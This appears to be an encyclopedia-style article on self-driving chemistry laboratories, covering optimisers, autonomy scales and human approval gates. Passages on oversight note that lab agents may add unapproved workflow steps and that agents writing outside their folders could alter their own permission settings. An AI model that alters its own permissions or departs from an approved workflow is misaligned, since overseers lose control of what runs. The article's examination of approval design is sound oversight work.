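# Human approval and autonomous execution in self-running chemistry laboratories

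## How a self-running chemistry laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory, or self-running laboratory, is one in which software chooses successive experiments from earlier results and automated equipment carries them out. Chemists use such laboratories mainly to search for things like the conditions that give the most product or a mixture with a particular property. Ordinary laboratory robots do not choose their experiments, so a robot that fills 96 wells from a list is laboratory automation. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for systems that also select and interpret experiments in a closed loop, meaning that results determine the next experiment without a person in between.

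The idea of a self-running laboratory is about two decades old. King and his colleagues built Adam, a "Robot Scientist" that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them, and then Eve, which applied the same loop to drug screening. King, assessing his own work, credits Eve with the architecture of the modern self-driving laboratory. Chemists added machine-readable procedures with the Chemputer (2019), a modular synthesis robot with its own programming language, and XDL (2020), a format that turns published recipes into files a robot can execute. Researchers began using language models as planners in 2023.

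### One reaction through the cycle

Chemical research runs in a design-make-test-analyse cycle, in which researchers plan an experiment, prepare it, measure and interpret the result, then plan the next experiment. Engineers automated much of the making and testing first. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* that going from analysis back to design is the hard step, because it requires weighing a new result against earlier ones, the goal and the practical constraints.

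*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides the laboratory into three parts: automated hardware, the artificial intelligence that designs experiments, and orchestration software, which schedules work, sends it to the machines and stores the data. Here, "planner" means any software that proposes experiments.

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign (a series of experiments with one objective) that includes all these parts. The reaction used in the campaign attaches a trifluoromethyl group, one carbon atom carrying three fluorines, to an organic molecule using a light-absorbing catalyst. The experiments ran on RoboChem-Flex, a low-cost platform that pumps reagents through an illuminated reactor instead of mixing them in a flask.

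In the first stage, design, the operator supplied files listing the available chemicals, the permitted ranges and the stock concentrations. The planner consisted of a language-model agent, Óptima, and an optimisation algorithm. Óptima turned the files into a search space of seven variables: the choice of photocatalyst and of oxidant, the amount of each, the amount of the reagent that supplies the trifluoromethyl group, the time the mixture stays in the reactor and the brightness of the light. It then chose six deliberately varied starting experiments, and the algorithm chose the seventeen that followed.

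To make the product, a campaign program sends each request to RoboBridge, a control service on the robot's own computer. RoboBridge rejects any request that conflicts with the hardware's capabilities or current state. Robotic samplers and syringe pumps then deliver the reagents to the reactor.

In the test stage, an instrument recorded a fluorine nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, in which different fluorine-containing molecules give signals at different positions. Analysis code looked for a peak where the product should appear, calculated a yield from it and marked the analysis as passed or failed. Only results from passing runs with a usable yield went back to the optimiser, which then proposed the next condition.

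Results came in about once an hour. The best yield among the six starting experiments was 30.0%. It rose to 48.5% while the algorithm was balancing yield against reagent and light use, and to 58.8% after the operator asked for yield alone. A human-directed campaign on the same platform, which also used an optimisation algorithm, reached 70.9% in 50 experiments. It had reached 63.9% when its spending on consumables matched that of the autonomous campaign. The autonomous loop works, but it did not find the best conditions, and one campaign on each side is too few to conclude much more.

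Orchestration was simple in RoboChem-Flex because it ran one experiment at a time. The program submitted a job, checked its status at intervals and saved the record. A laboratory with several shared machines has to schedule their use. *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that moves 96-well plates between a liquid handler, a robotic arm, a chromatograph and a reactor station. Before its scheduler releases a block of tasks, it checks that the equipment is working and that no running job needs the same machine at the same time. It also simulates the movement of plates to detect gridlock in advance.

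### How the optimiser picks the next experiment

RoboChem-Flex ran Bayesian optimisation, the most widely used method for choosing the next experiment. It suits chemistry because experiments are slow and expensive, and nobody has a formula for the yield. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) describe the loop in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*: gather some initial data, fit a model, score the untested conditions, run the one with the highest score, add the result and fit the model again.

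The model, usually a Gaussian process, gives two numbers for every untested condition $x$: a predicted yield $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. It rests on the assumption that similar conditions give similar yields, so the uncertainty is small near past experiments and large far from them. A separate rule, the acquisition function, combines the two numbers into a score. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which the true yield $f(x)$ would beat the best yield so far, counting any shortfall as zero:

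$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,f(x)-y_{\text{best}})\right]=(\mu-y_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-y_{\text{best}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. A condition can score well because its predicted yield is high or because its prediction is uncertain. The three rounds below use invented numbers, with two candidates per round and scores in percentage points.

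| Round | Best yield so far | Candidate | Prediction | Expected improvement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Small change to the best run | 33 ± 3% | 3.2 | Not run |
| 1 | 30% | Untried photocatalyst | 28 ± 12% | 3.9 | 41% |
| 2 | 41% | New photocatalyst, longer in reactor | 44 ± 5% | 3.8 | 39% |
| 2 | 41% | New photocatalyst, brighter light | 40 ± 6% | 1.9 | Not run |
| 3 | 41% | New photocatalyst, longer still | 38 ± 4% | 0.5 | Not run |
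| 3 | 41% | New photocatalyst, brighter light | 39 ± 6% | 1.5 | 48% |

In the first round, the untried photocatalyst is chosen even though its predicted yield is below the current best, because the prediction is uncertain enough that a large gain is possible. The second round gives a disappointing result, but it still lowers the predicted yield for even longer reaction times, which makes brighter light the better option.

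An incorrectly recorded result can still misdirect the optimiser. Möller and colleagues also ran Óptima on a platform called RAISE, looking for a mixture of ethanol and surfactant whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The campaign program recorded every failed evaluation as 180°, an extremely poor score. One failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the stock solutions could not produce. After it, the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two more failures came at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results at that stage. The chemistry was fine in both cases, but a backlight had shifted slightly and the image software could not trace the droplet. The 180° entries pushed the search away from a promising region. The agent reviewed the data, identified the encoding as the problem and proposed treating failures as missing values, which the operator approved. The experimentalist,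 rather than the agent, found the shifted backlight.

### What a language-model agent adds

Bayesian optimisation needs someone to write a numerical objective, define the variables and connect the software to the machine. An agent, meaning a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, can do much of this work. Once the chemist states the goal in ordinary language, the agent can search the literature, draft a search space, write the control code and interpret the output. Two early examples are Coscientist, which joined GPT-4 to document search, code execution and laboratory equipment, and ChemCrow, which gave a language model 18 chemistry tools. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats both as evidence that such systems can automate parts of the experimental cycle within a bounded set-up, but does not treat them as general scientists that can work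 unattended.

On RoboChem-Flex, the 1,108 language-model calls cost about $110, more than the chemistry. Language models also introduce kinds of error that a fixed script does not. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) lists missing steps, steps in the wrong order and misread conditions among the mistakes language models make when interpreting experimental procedures.

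Other errors are harder to spot because nothing crashes. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 1,078 tasks from all four stages of the cycle, using laboratory simulators and published measurements instead of live experiments. The best model scored 0.545 out of 1, which probably understates what the strongest agents can do, because the test left out the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Agents often ran their tools successfully and then submitted chemically invalid answers. For example, a quantum-chemistry calculation can finish normally and return a plausible energy for the wrong electronic state. This type of error matters more here than the score, because it means that a log showing every tool finished without an error is weak evidence that the chemistry is right.

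Agents may also not learn from the experiments they run. Möller and colleagues cite a study in which Gupta and colleagues randomly shuffled the measured outcomes and found that the agent performed about as well as before. Its choices apparently came from the language model's training rather than the new data. This is a good reason for Óptima to have the agent set up and supervise the campaign while a conventional optimiser makes most of the repeated choices.

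### Automation and autonomy

Automation means machines carrying out steps that a person has specified. Autonomy is the range of decisions a system may make without a person specifying or approving them. Canty and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They describe automation as making a process happen without human intervention, and autonomy as using feedback and adaptive decisions to give the system some choice over how it acts.

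A laboratory can have either automation or autonomy without the other. Canty and colleagues note that a perfectly specified process leaves no room for autonomy. A synthesis robot executing a fixed file may work unattended all night without making any decisions. An autonomous platform can include human agents, because a person is sometimes the most efficient way to get a task done. In the Toronto experiment of Liu and colleagues, people prepared a plate of 28 reactions, and a language-model agent decided in what order to measure them and which measurements to repeat. Researchers have proposed various scales of autonomy, but the number of robots in a laboratory doesn't determine its place on any of them.

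Autonomy also makes a laboratory's work harder to follow. The software agents on the Massachusetts platform can insert steps into a workflow to get around an obstacle or isolate a product, and Canty and colleagues acknowledge that the completed workflow may differ substantially from the one its designer proposed. A person who approved the original workflow may therefore not have approved the one that ran.

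### Where a person can step in

A person can make or change a decision at six points in the cycle. The two campaigns that Möller and colleagues ran include examples of all six.

1. Objective. The operator first asked for high yield under greener conditions, then for yield alone. The agent wrote the formula for "greener" itself, so even here part of the decision had passed to software.
2. Search space. The operator's files allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%. The agent found that the installed lamps had only five settings and restricted the search to those. On RAISE, it lowered the ethanol limit from 60% to 50% after the operator approved the change.
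3. Plan. Before contacting any hardware, the agent wrote out its experimental request as a document for the operator to inspect.
4. Start of run. RoboBridge would not begin the chemistry until a technician on site had certified that the right vials were in the right places. Software that only has an inventory file cannot confirm this.
5. Fault. When a run failed before analysis, the agent either retried it or paused the campaign. A supervising program would have halted everything after five consecutive results with zero yield or no product peak, since such a streak suggests a broken instrument. Physical repairs still fall to people: Lee and colleagues know of no current system that can clean up a spill or re-park a malfunctioning robotic arm by itself.
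6. Result. The very first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, with the analysis marked as passed. That could mean no product or a missed peak. The operator told the agent to investigate, and the raw spectrum showed only baseline where the product peak should have been, so the zero was real.

An approval gate, a point that work cannot pass until an authorised person consents, could sit at any of the six, and its position affects how often the laboratory waits. A gate on the objective or search space would normally stop work once per campaign, whereas a gate on the plan would stop it for every experiment. The RoboChem-Flex platform was busy for only 34 of the campaign's 128 hours. Nights and a hardware stop of nearly two days account for most of the rest, which suggests that the campaign's pace already depended largely on when people were available.

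## Degrees of autonomy, from fixed procedures to open-ended research

Laboratories called "autonomous" differ widely in which decisions the software makes. Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State University, says in Lab Manager's *Do AI-Driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* that research teams define the word differently, which makes their systems hard to compare. Five arrangements cover most of the range.

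1. Fixed procedure. A person writes every step and every setting, and the machine carries them out.
2. Designed batch. Software proposes a set of experiments within ranges that a person has chosen. A person starts the batch and decides afterwards whether to run another.
3. Closed loop. Software picks each next experiment from the results so far, but it cannot change the search space, meaning the variables and their ranges.
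4. Adaptive loop. Software may also change the search space or the method, for example by adding a solvent or raising a temperature limit.
5. Open-ended research. Software chooses the question.

A closed-loop laboratory can run experiments in batches. *Autonomous Chemical Experiments* (Seifrid, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes a campaign at Merck that improved a palladium-catalysed coupling in batches of eight. The loop was closed because two algorithms chose each new batch from the measurements on the last one. The platform completed 192 reactions in four days.

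### One coupling reaction across the spectrum

A Buchwald–Hartwig coupling uses a palladium catalyst to attach a nitrogen-containing molecule to a carbon ring. Pilon, Savino and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*, optimised two such couplings on RoboChem-Flex, the platform that Óptima later ran on. Four of the eight variables they searched are enough to show how the degrees of autonomy differ: temperature (110–150 °C), time in the reactor (10–90 minutes), amount of catalyst (one to five molecules per hundred molecules of starting material) and amount of base (one to three molecules per molecule of starting material). These ranges come from the paper, and the rest of this example is invented.

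With a fixed procedure, the chemist specifies 130 °C, 60 minutes, 3% catalyst and two parts base, and the robot runs exactly those conditions. If the yield is poor, the chemist decides what to try next. For a designed batch, the chemist supplies a range for each of the four variables and asks for eight experiments. The software spreads the experiments across those ranges, and the chemist reads the list, removes one that would waste catalyst and starts the run.

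In a closed loop, the chemist supplies the same ranges and a budget of 40 experiments, then leaves. If the yield keeps rising as the temperature approaches the 150 °C limit, the software can go no higher, and its best result will be at the edge of the permitted space. An adaptive loop could raise the limit to 170 °C. Pilon and colleagues ran their couplings in dimethylformamide, which boils at about 153 °C at atmospheric pressure, so an experiment at 170 °C needs a reactor that can hold pressure, which none of the earlier experiments needed. In open-ended research, the software might stop optimising the yield and study why one of the catalysts fails with a particular amine.

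| Arrangement | Objective | Ranges | Next condition | Stopping | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Person | Person, as single values | Person | Person | Person |
| Designed batch | Person | Person | Software proposes, person starts | Person | Person |
| Closed loop | Person | Person | Software | Software, within a person's budget | Software between experiments, person at the end |
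| Adaptive loop | Person | Software, starting from a person's ranges | Software | Software, within a person's budget | Software between experiments, person at the end |
| Open-ended research | Software, perhaps within a field a person names | Software | Software | Software | Software |

A person sets the objective in every row except the last. A laboratory can therefore be called "autonomous" and run for weeks without help even when a person has chosen the question it investigates.

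In Pilon and colleagues' campaigns, people made two decisions outside the closed loop. One was whether to extend the search space when looking for conditions that swap a hydrogen atom for deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The best conditions lay at the upper limit of that space, and the researchers note that a stronger lamp or longer reaction times might do better. They kept the limit because the extra work was outside the scope of the study. An adaptive loop could have decided whether to extend it.

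The other decision was to change the objective. The platform was optimising an enzyme reaction that produces a wanted alcohol and a closely related side product. After it found good conditions for the wanted alcohol, the researchers set it to maximise the side product instead, so that they could characterise that compound and test its biological activity. The optimiser found suitable conditions within three rounds. It selected the conditions in both campaigns, but the researchers had to change the objective because an algorithm that maximises one product's peak had no means of switching to the other.

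A more autonomous system can still require human approval. On the RAISE platform, Óptima proposed a new ethanol limit and the operator approved it. The experimental loop was adaptive, but changing its search space required the operator's approval.

### Levels borrowed from driving

Most published scales of laboratory autonomy copy the levels that SAE International, an engineering standards body, wrote for driving automation. Those run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car does. Beal and Rogers (2020), in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, adapted them by treating the investigator as the laboratory's "driver". They point out that separate subsystems supervised by the investigator can meet the lower three levels, but the upper three require an integrated system that can run in a closed loop. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic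 Interventions* (2026) also sorts laboratories into five levels based on the driving model.

Tobias and Wahab (2025) give a full scale of laboratory autonomy in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*. At Level 1, a machine helps with defined tasks such as dispensing liquids. At Level 2, software takes over at least one intellectual task, such as planning a workflow. At Level 3, the minimum for a self-driving laboratory, the system runs repeated cycles, learns from each and needs a person only when something anomalous happens. At Level 4, the system can also revise the hypotheses a person gave it at the start. At Level 5, a person sets high-level goals and the system does the rest. Tobias and Wahab knew of no laboratory that had reached Level 5.

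The scale measures how much of the scientific method runs without a person, not how hard the science is. Level 3 includes a 1988 platform with a robotic arm and a spectrophotometer, which raised the yield of a reaction by changing the amount of one reagent or the reaction time. It also includes a 2020 mobile robot that moved around a laboratory, operated the equipment and ran 688 experiments in eight days.

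A passenger tells even a Level 5 car where to go, but laboratory scales differ on whether people still choose the goal at Level 5. Tobias and Wahab keep that role for people. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) does too, describing a Level 5 at which people set goals and receive results. On King's scale, a Level 4 system formulates subsidiary questions within a broad field that people define, and a Level 5 system can identify important scientific problems for itself. "Level 5" could thus describe a laboratory where someone chose the research topic or one where nobody did, and that difference matters greatly when deciding what needs approval.

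### Separate ratings for hardware and software

A single autonomy level also doesn't separate thinking from physical handling. Seifrid and colleagues divide the challenges of building a self-driving laboratory into cognitive processes, such as coping with an unexpected product, and motor function, such as dispensing a few milligrams of powder. They consider human and robotic strengths roughly opposite. They compare a mixed workflow, in which chemists do the steps the robot can't, to a car with Level 2 or Level 3 automation.

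*Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science* (Tom and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar division into a grid, described by Tobias and Wahab, that scores hardware and software separately from 0 to 3. Hardware scores 0 if people do the experiments by hand, 1 if machines do isolated tasks, 2 if machines do several tasks in succession and 3 if people only restock, reset and maintain the machines. Software scores 0 if people design everything, 1 if a computer selects the experiments for a single cycle, 2 if it does so over repeated cycles and 3 if it also sets the search space. An overall Level 4 requires at least 2 on both scores, and Level 5 requires 3 on both.

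Two systems that Tobias and Wahab discuss show why the split is useful. Robots at the University of Liverpool carried out a long and awkward physical workflow, growing crystals, preparing samples and measuring them by X-ray diffraction, but they completed only one experimental cycle. By contrast, a 2022 coupling study used a machine-learning model of reaction yield, but people dispensed the liquids, loaded the vials and did the analysis.

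Tobias and Wahab think software autonomy matters more for science, because laboratory robots almost never do anything that a person couldn't do. Hardware autonomy matters more for oversight than this argument suggests, because someone who has to load every vial sees each experiment before it starts, even if no rule requires a review. As the hardware score rises, that informal check disappears, and a laboratory that still wants a check has to add a formal one.

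The grid also doesn't account for the objective. A computer that sets the search space gets the top software score even if a person chose the goal. Read literally, the grid comes close to giving Level 5 to Óptima, which turned an operator's files into a search space and pursued the operator's goal. On King's scale, the same system would sit nearer Level 3, where software works within a predefined question and experimental space.

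A newer scheme, the progressive automation model, separates the intellectual work as well. According to R&D World's account of a paper in the journal *SLAS Technology*, the model grades method, analysis and hypothesis separately as assistance, partial automation or complete automation. A laboratory need not advance in order, so it can completely automate data analysis while people still write the hypotheses with a little software help. Most reaction optimisers probably fit this pattern. The model also rules out "fully blind" automation on ethical grounds and calls for people to validate the work at every transition in the cycle, so even complete automation includes a supervisor.

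### Measuring what the person does

*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) defines four modes of autonomy by the part people play in running the system.

- Piecewise: a person carries data from the platform to the algorithm and carries the algorithm's choices back.
- Semi-closed-loop: platform and algorithm communicate directly, but a person still has to do something in each round, usually taking a measurement or resetting equipment.
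- Closed-loop: experiments, resetting, analysis and selection all run without a person.
- Self-motivated: the system defines and pursues its own scientific objectives. No platform had done this when they wrote.

They see some advantages in the lower modes. In a piecewise system, a scientist can filter out erroneous conditions and fix faults as they arise, which suits expensive experiments and equipment that breaks down often. However, piecewise work is usually impractical for methods that need a lot of data.

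Degree of autonomy is one of Volk and Abolhasani's seven metrics. The others are operational lifetime, throughput, precision, material usage, accessible parameter space (the range of conditions a platform can reach) and optimisation efficiency. Operational lifetime bears most directly on supervision, and they want four figures for it: demonstrated and theoretical, each with and without assistance. In their own microdroplet reactor, one ingredient degraded within two days, so someone had to prepare a fresh supply that often. The reactor could otherwise run for a month without stopping or cleaning, so its demonstrated lifetime was two days unassisted and up to a month assisted.

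Volk and Abolhasani class that reactor as closed-loop, although a person still has to visit it every two days. The term describes how the reactor runs between visits. Anyone planning oversight also needs to know how long that interval is, which may be hard to find out because, according to Volk and Abolhasani, few papers report more about a system than the case study required.

Neither the mode nor the lifetime shows how often a person has to consent to something. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a number for that, the mandatory human-intervention rate:

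$$R_{\rm H}=\frac{N_{\rm gate}}{N_{\rm decision}}$$

$N_{\rm gate}$ counts the points where a person must intervene, and $N_{\rm decision}$ counts the consequential decisions in the workflow. These counts are meant to distinguish systems that have the same level of autonomy but depend on people to different degrees.

Suppose the coupling campaign runs as an adaptive loop with 46 decisions: 40 choices of condition, four changes to the ranges, one decision to stop and one to accept the final result. A laboratory that requires consent for each change of range and for the final result has five gates, which gives a rate of 0.11. Requiring consent only for the final result lowers the rate to 0.02.

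A serious weakness of the ratio is that it gives every gate the same weight. A third laboratory could require consent for ten routine conditions and the final result, but not for changes of range. Its ratio would be 0.24, the highest of the three, yet its software could go to 170 °C without approval. The ratio is only useful alongside a list of which decisions have gates.

### One system, several levels

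The scales measure different things, so they sometimes rate the same laboratory differently. Tobias and Wahab put the mobile robot of 2020 at Level 3. In *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*, Mroz, Basford and colleagues (2025) put the same robot at A4 on a scale from A1 to A5, one step above the original RoboChem.

Sources disagree more sharply about A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. Tobias and Wahab give it Level 4. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which sets out a scale for large shared research facilities, uses it as the example of Level 5 and treats "full autonomy" and "self-driving laboratory" as synonyms. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* had put self-driving laboratories in general at Level 3. The lower ratings seem more accurate, because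 people gave A-Lab its target compounds.

Some scales define levels of autonomy partly by who gives permission. In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026), a person authorises the work at L3, while at L4 the system acts within a predefined safe domain. A laboratory could move towards L4 by deciding to trust the system more and changing its approval rules, while keeping the same robots and planner. On Volk and Abolhasani's scale, by contrast, a system moves from semi-closed-loop to closed-loop when someone automates the remaining manual steps.

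*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes another spectrum, from robotic laboratories through self-driving and "dark" laboratories to agentic ones. A dark laboratory aims for sustained operation and handles its own faults. An agentic laboratory turns a scientific goal into plans and calls to software tools. These types are hard to rank on a single scale, because a language-model agent can plan all the work in a laboratory that still stops when a tube is blocked.

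### RoboChem-Flex and Coscientist

RoboChem-Flex fits two of Volk and Abolhasani's modes, depending on whether an analytical instrument is connected to it. In four of Pilon and colleagues' six main case studies, a connected instrument measured each product and the loop ran by itself. The other two were semi-closed-loop, using what the team calls a human-in-the-loop workflow. The robot collected samples, people analysed them on a separate chromatograph, and the results went back to the optimiser.

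The chemist in this setup supplied labour, although "human in the loop" suggests some control over the experiments. Pilon and colleagues describe no step at which the chemist approves or rejects the optimiser's next choice. The arrangement was meant to save money. According to University of Amsterdam's *RoboChem Flex* (2026), the platform costs about $5,000 and a built-in analytical instrument could cost far more, so the human-in-the-loop option lets a group use equipment that its department already shares.

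Óptima's campaign on the same platform reversed this arrangement. The instrument measured every product automatically, while an operator set the objective and could inspect the experimental request before it went to the hardware. By Volk and Abolhasani's definition, measurement in that campaign was more autonomous than in the human-in-the-loop studies, yet a person had more control over the campaign, because what a person can refuse matters more than whether one is in the loop.

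Coscientist is harder to place. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* as a system that autonomously designs, plans and performs complex experiments. One of its six demonstration tasks was optimising palladium-catalysed cross-couplings, the broad family that includes the worked example. This was an early sign that a general language model might do work that chemists had been giving to specialised optimisers.

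Kumar and colleagues nevertheless classify Coscientist, like ChemCrow, as a tool-using agent, and have a separate category for systems that connect decision-making software to physical laboratory equipment. Coscientist arguably fits either category, since its tools included experimental automation. Kumar and colleagues also warn against crediting a language model alone with a result that the model, optimiser, control software and instruments produced together.

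Software said to have "optimised" a reaction may have run every condition it proposed, or it may have chosen among reactions that chemists had already measured and looked up the yields. The choices may be identical, but only in the first case do chemicals go into a reactor, so only then does it matter who approved the experiment. In both cases the goal comes from outside the software. For example, researchers chose the six tasks for Coscientist.

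King's biology robots Adam and Eve also worked within research programmes that people had set up, although Tobias and Wahab place them at Level 4, above most self-driving laboratories.

### Why the level is a poor guide to hazard

King says researchers should report risk separately from autonomy, along with capability, generality, scale, reliability and scientific significance. The worked example shows why risk needs its own measure, since the closed loop can make 40 unsupervised choices while staying below its solvent's boiling point. A fixed procedure that heats half a litre of an unstable peroxide would be more dangerous, even though it would rank lowest on every scale in this section.

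The amount of hazardous material in use is often a better guide to risk than the level of autonomy. Volk and Abolhasani ask researchers to report how much hazardous material is active in a platform at once, because a failure involving a small volume is easier to contain. They list this under material usage, so someone who reads only the autonomy level will miss it. RoboChem-Flex uses 5–50 micromoles of material per run, typically a few milligrams of a small organic molecule, in both its closed-loop and human-in-the-loop modes.

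The appropriate level of autonomy also depends on the setting. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* treats Level 5 as a goal for chemistry laboratories run by their owners, but as an unacceptable operational risk at national facilities shared by many research groups, where failures are expensive and experiments vary too much from one user to the next.

Researchers do not always want the highest level of autonomy. Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who work in materials science laboratories, and the 102 responses included uses where partial automation was preferable to a full self-driving laboratory.

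A good safety record can justify giving a system more autonomy. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes that a system move up a level only after enough incident-free operations, typically hundreds. This is sensible for a closed loop, whose next experiment resembles its previous ones. It works less well for an adaptive loop, which may move to new conditions, because several hundred safe runs below 150 °C are weak evidence that the first run at 170 °C will be safe.

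## Types of human approval and what they cost

A laboratory could let its planner choose freely below 150 °C but require a chemist's consent before the first run at 170 °C. The protection this gives depends on what the chemist approves, when they approve it, what information they have, and whether a refusal stops the work.

In the Toronto experiment, Liu and colleagues used a gate that shows all four. The researcher approved the agent's measurement campaign as a whole, before the first sample injection. A card in the project's chat window showed the objective, permitted wells, measurement method and maximum number of injections. If the researcher pressed "Deny", the plan stayed a draft and nothing reached the instrument's queue. The agent could revise the plan and ask again, but could not approve it itself.

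A reviewer can only catch faults that show up in the information they are given. When the backlight shifted on the RAISE platform, even a careful reading of the plans for the next mixtures would not have revealed the problem.

A human's refusal is effective only if the planner can't get around it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that run scientific computing workflows. They can freely edit files in the user's project folders, but the software always asks the user before they write elsewhere in the home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. If an experiment runs by default when nobody answers in time, the approval step only delays it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that when a request goes unanswered, the system should send a reminder, take a safe default or abort.

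### Six kinds of gate

| Gate | What the person approves | When | What they can see | What refusal stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among proposals | One or more experiments from the planner's list | After each round of proposals | The candidate conditions | The rejected candidates |
| Sign-off on a protocol | Steps, amounts and settings | Before the procedure's first use | The written procedure | Every run of that procedure |
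| Consent to start a run | Starting now, with this set-up | Just before the run | The actual vials and equipment | That run |
| Approval of a campaign | Objective, ranges, methods and budget | Once, before the first experiment | The limits, but not the experiments | The whole campaign |
| Review of exceptions | The response to an event defined in advance | When the event happens | The fault and the data so far | The paused work |
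| Sign-off on results | A measurement or conclusion | After the experiment | The data | Use of the result |

A chemist might give the first three approvals within minutes of each other, but each covers different faults. Suppose the planner in the coupling campaign offers runs at 130 °C and 145 °C, and the chemist picks 130 °C. That choice doesn't establish that the procedure adds the reagents in the right order, which protocol sign-off covers. Neither decision would reveal an empty vial. Someone at the bench has to check for that, which is why RoboBridge waited for a technician to certify the vials. When selecting, the chemist also needs to be able to reject every option, because the best one on the list may still be a bad experiment.

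Sign-off on results comes too late to prevent an accident or save material. It can still keep a bad measurement out of the optimiser or a publication, but only if the result is held back until someone approves it.

A laboratory can also decide which types of action need human approval. In *PegasusAI Studio*, agents can read logs without approval but always need it to submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. A chemistry laboratory could similarly let an agent read data and draft plans without approval, but require approval before the agent moves a liquid or turns on a heater.

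### Safeguards that are not gates

AutoLabs is a language-model system for automated chemistry at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. R&D World lists its safeguards as automatic validation, prompts asking users to confirm ambiguous details, logging, and human review before execution, which is the only approval gate among them.

A planner asks a clarifying question only when it detects its own uncertainty, so a planner that is confident and wrong will not ask. *A2H* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents to contact people, gives the example of a software agent that has written a fix but can't determine which of two configuration files is active. Its confidence falls below a threshold of 0.8, so it asks an engineer, who picks one. The engineer has chosen which file to change but has not necessarily judged whether the fix is good. Likewise, a chemist who tells a planner which of two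 bottles to use has not agreed to heat the contents to 150 °C.

With monitoring, the work continues whether or not anyone is watching. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sorts actions into three tiers: safe ones proceed automatically, recoverable ones proceed with a notification, and irreversible ones wait for approval. It calls the middle tier a "soft gate" because the user can undo the action. This makes sense for editing a file, but few physical steps in chemistry belong in that tier because most, such as mixing two reagents, can't be undone.

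Automatic checks compare a request with written rules. During the Toronto campaign, software blocked or deferred 12 requests, for reasons such as a full queue or a well that was already waiting. These checks work at night and take no one's time, but Liu and colleagues point out that theirs did not assess whether an experiment was hazardous. The word "gate" can mean either an automatic check or a person's approval, so a "gated" laboratory may have no human approver. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) uses the word for human validation before a computing workflow runs, and also for an earlier system in which machine-readable templates "gate" every action.

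If the person does nothing, an emergency stop lets the work continue, whereas a gate holds it back. The Toronto system's emergency stop blocks new submissions and keeps the agent from resuming the campaign, but it doesn't interrupt an injection that the instrument has already started.

### Cong's default rule

Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the laboratory AI system LabOS, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News in 2026 that the AI's instructions should include a default rule: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Scientists would set objectives, constraints and acceptable risks and interpret the results, while the AI handled routine execution.

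The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to foresee every bad action. A list of forbidden actions fails the first time a planner proposes a bad one that isn't on it. The rule is harder to apply to small departures from a protocol.

If the protocol specifies one injection per well, a literal reading requires approval to repeat a failed injection, even though a repeat in the Toronto campaign used only about 0.2 microlitres of sample. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulated campaigns by instructing the agent to retry a well once if its reference signal was too weak, then report it as unmeasurable. Such a limit is useful because an endless series of repeats would do harm, even though a single repeat does not. In the physical campaign, the software refused three repeated identical requests to prevent such a loop.

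Replacing a solvent is more serious. Suppose the dimethylformamide runs out during the coupling campaign and the planner proposes acetonitrile. Acetonitrile boils at about 82 °C, well below the campaign's 110–150 °C range, so the reactor would have to hold pressure. The default rule catches the swap if the protocol names dimethylformamide, but if the protocol only says "a polar aprotic solvent", acetonitrile fits the description and the planner can go ahead.

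This rule is hard to apply to self-driving laboratories. Canty and colleagues argue that autonomous systems need goals, whereas automated ones need exact instructions. A goal such as "Find the conditions with the best yield" doesn't state any actions, so a strict reading of the rule would require approval for every action and a loose reading would require none. The agents on the Massachusetts platform can also add isolation steps for each successful reaction, and nobody could list those steps before knowing which reactions would succeed. A laboratory could instead approve that type of step in advance.

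The wording also does not cover omissions. In the Toronto experiment, people added sodium thiosulfate to stop the oxidation before measuring the products. A planner that skipped such a step would take no unstated action, but the reaction could continue and spoil the measurement. The protocol also might not mention turning off a heater when the temperature climbs unexpectedly, and waiting for approval to do so would be dangerous. A better version would require approval for additions, omissions and substitutions, but let the software put the equipment into a safe state at any time.

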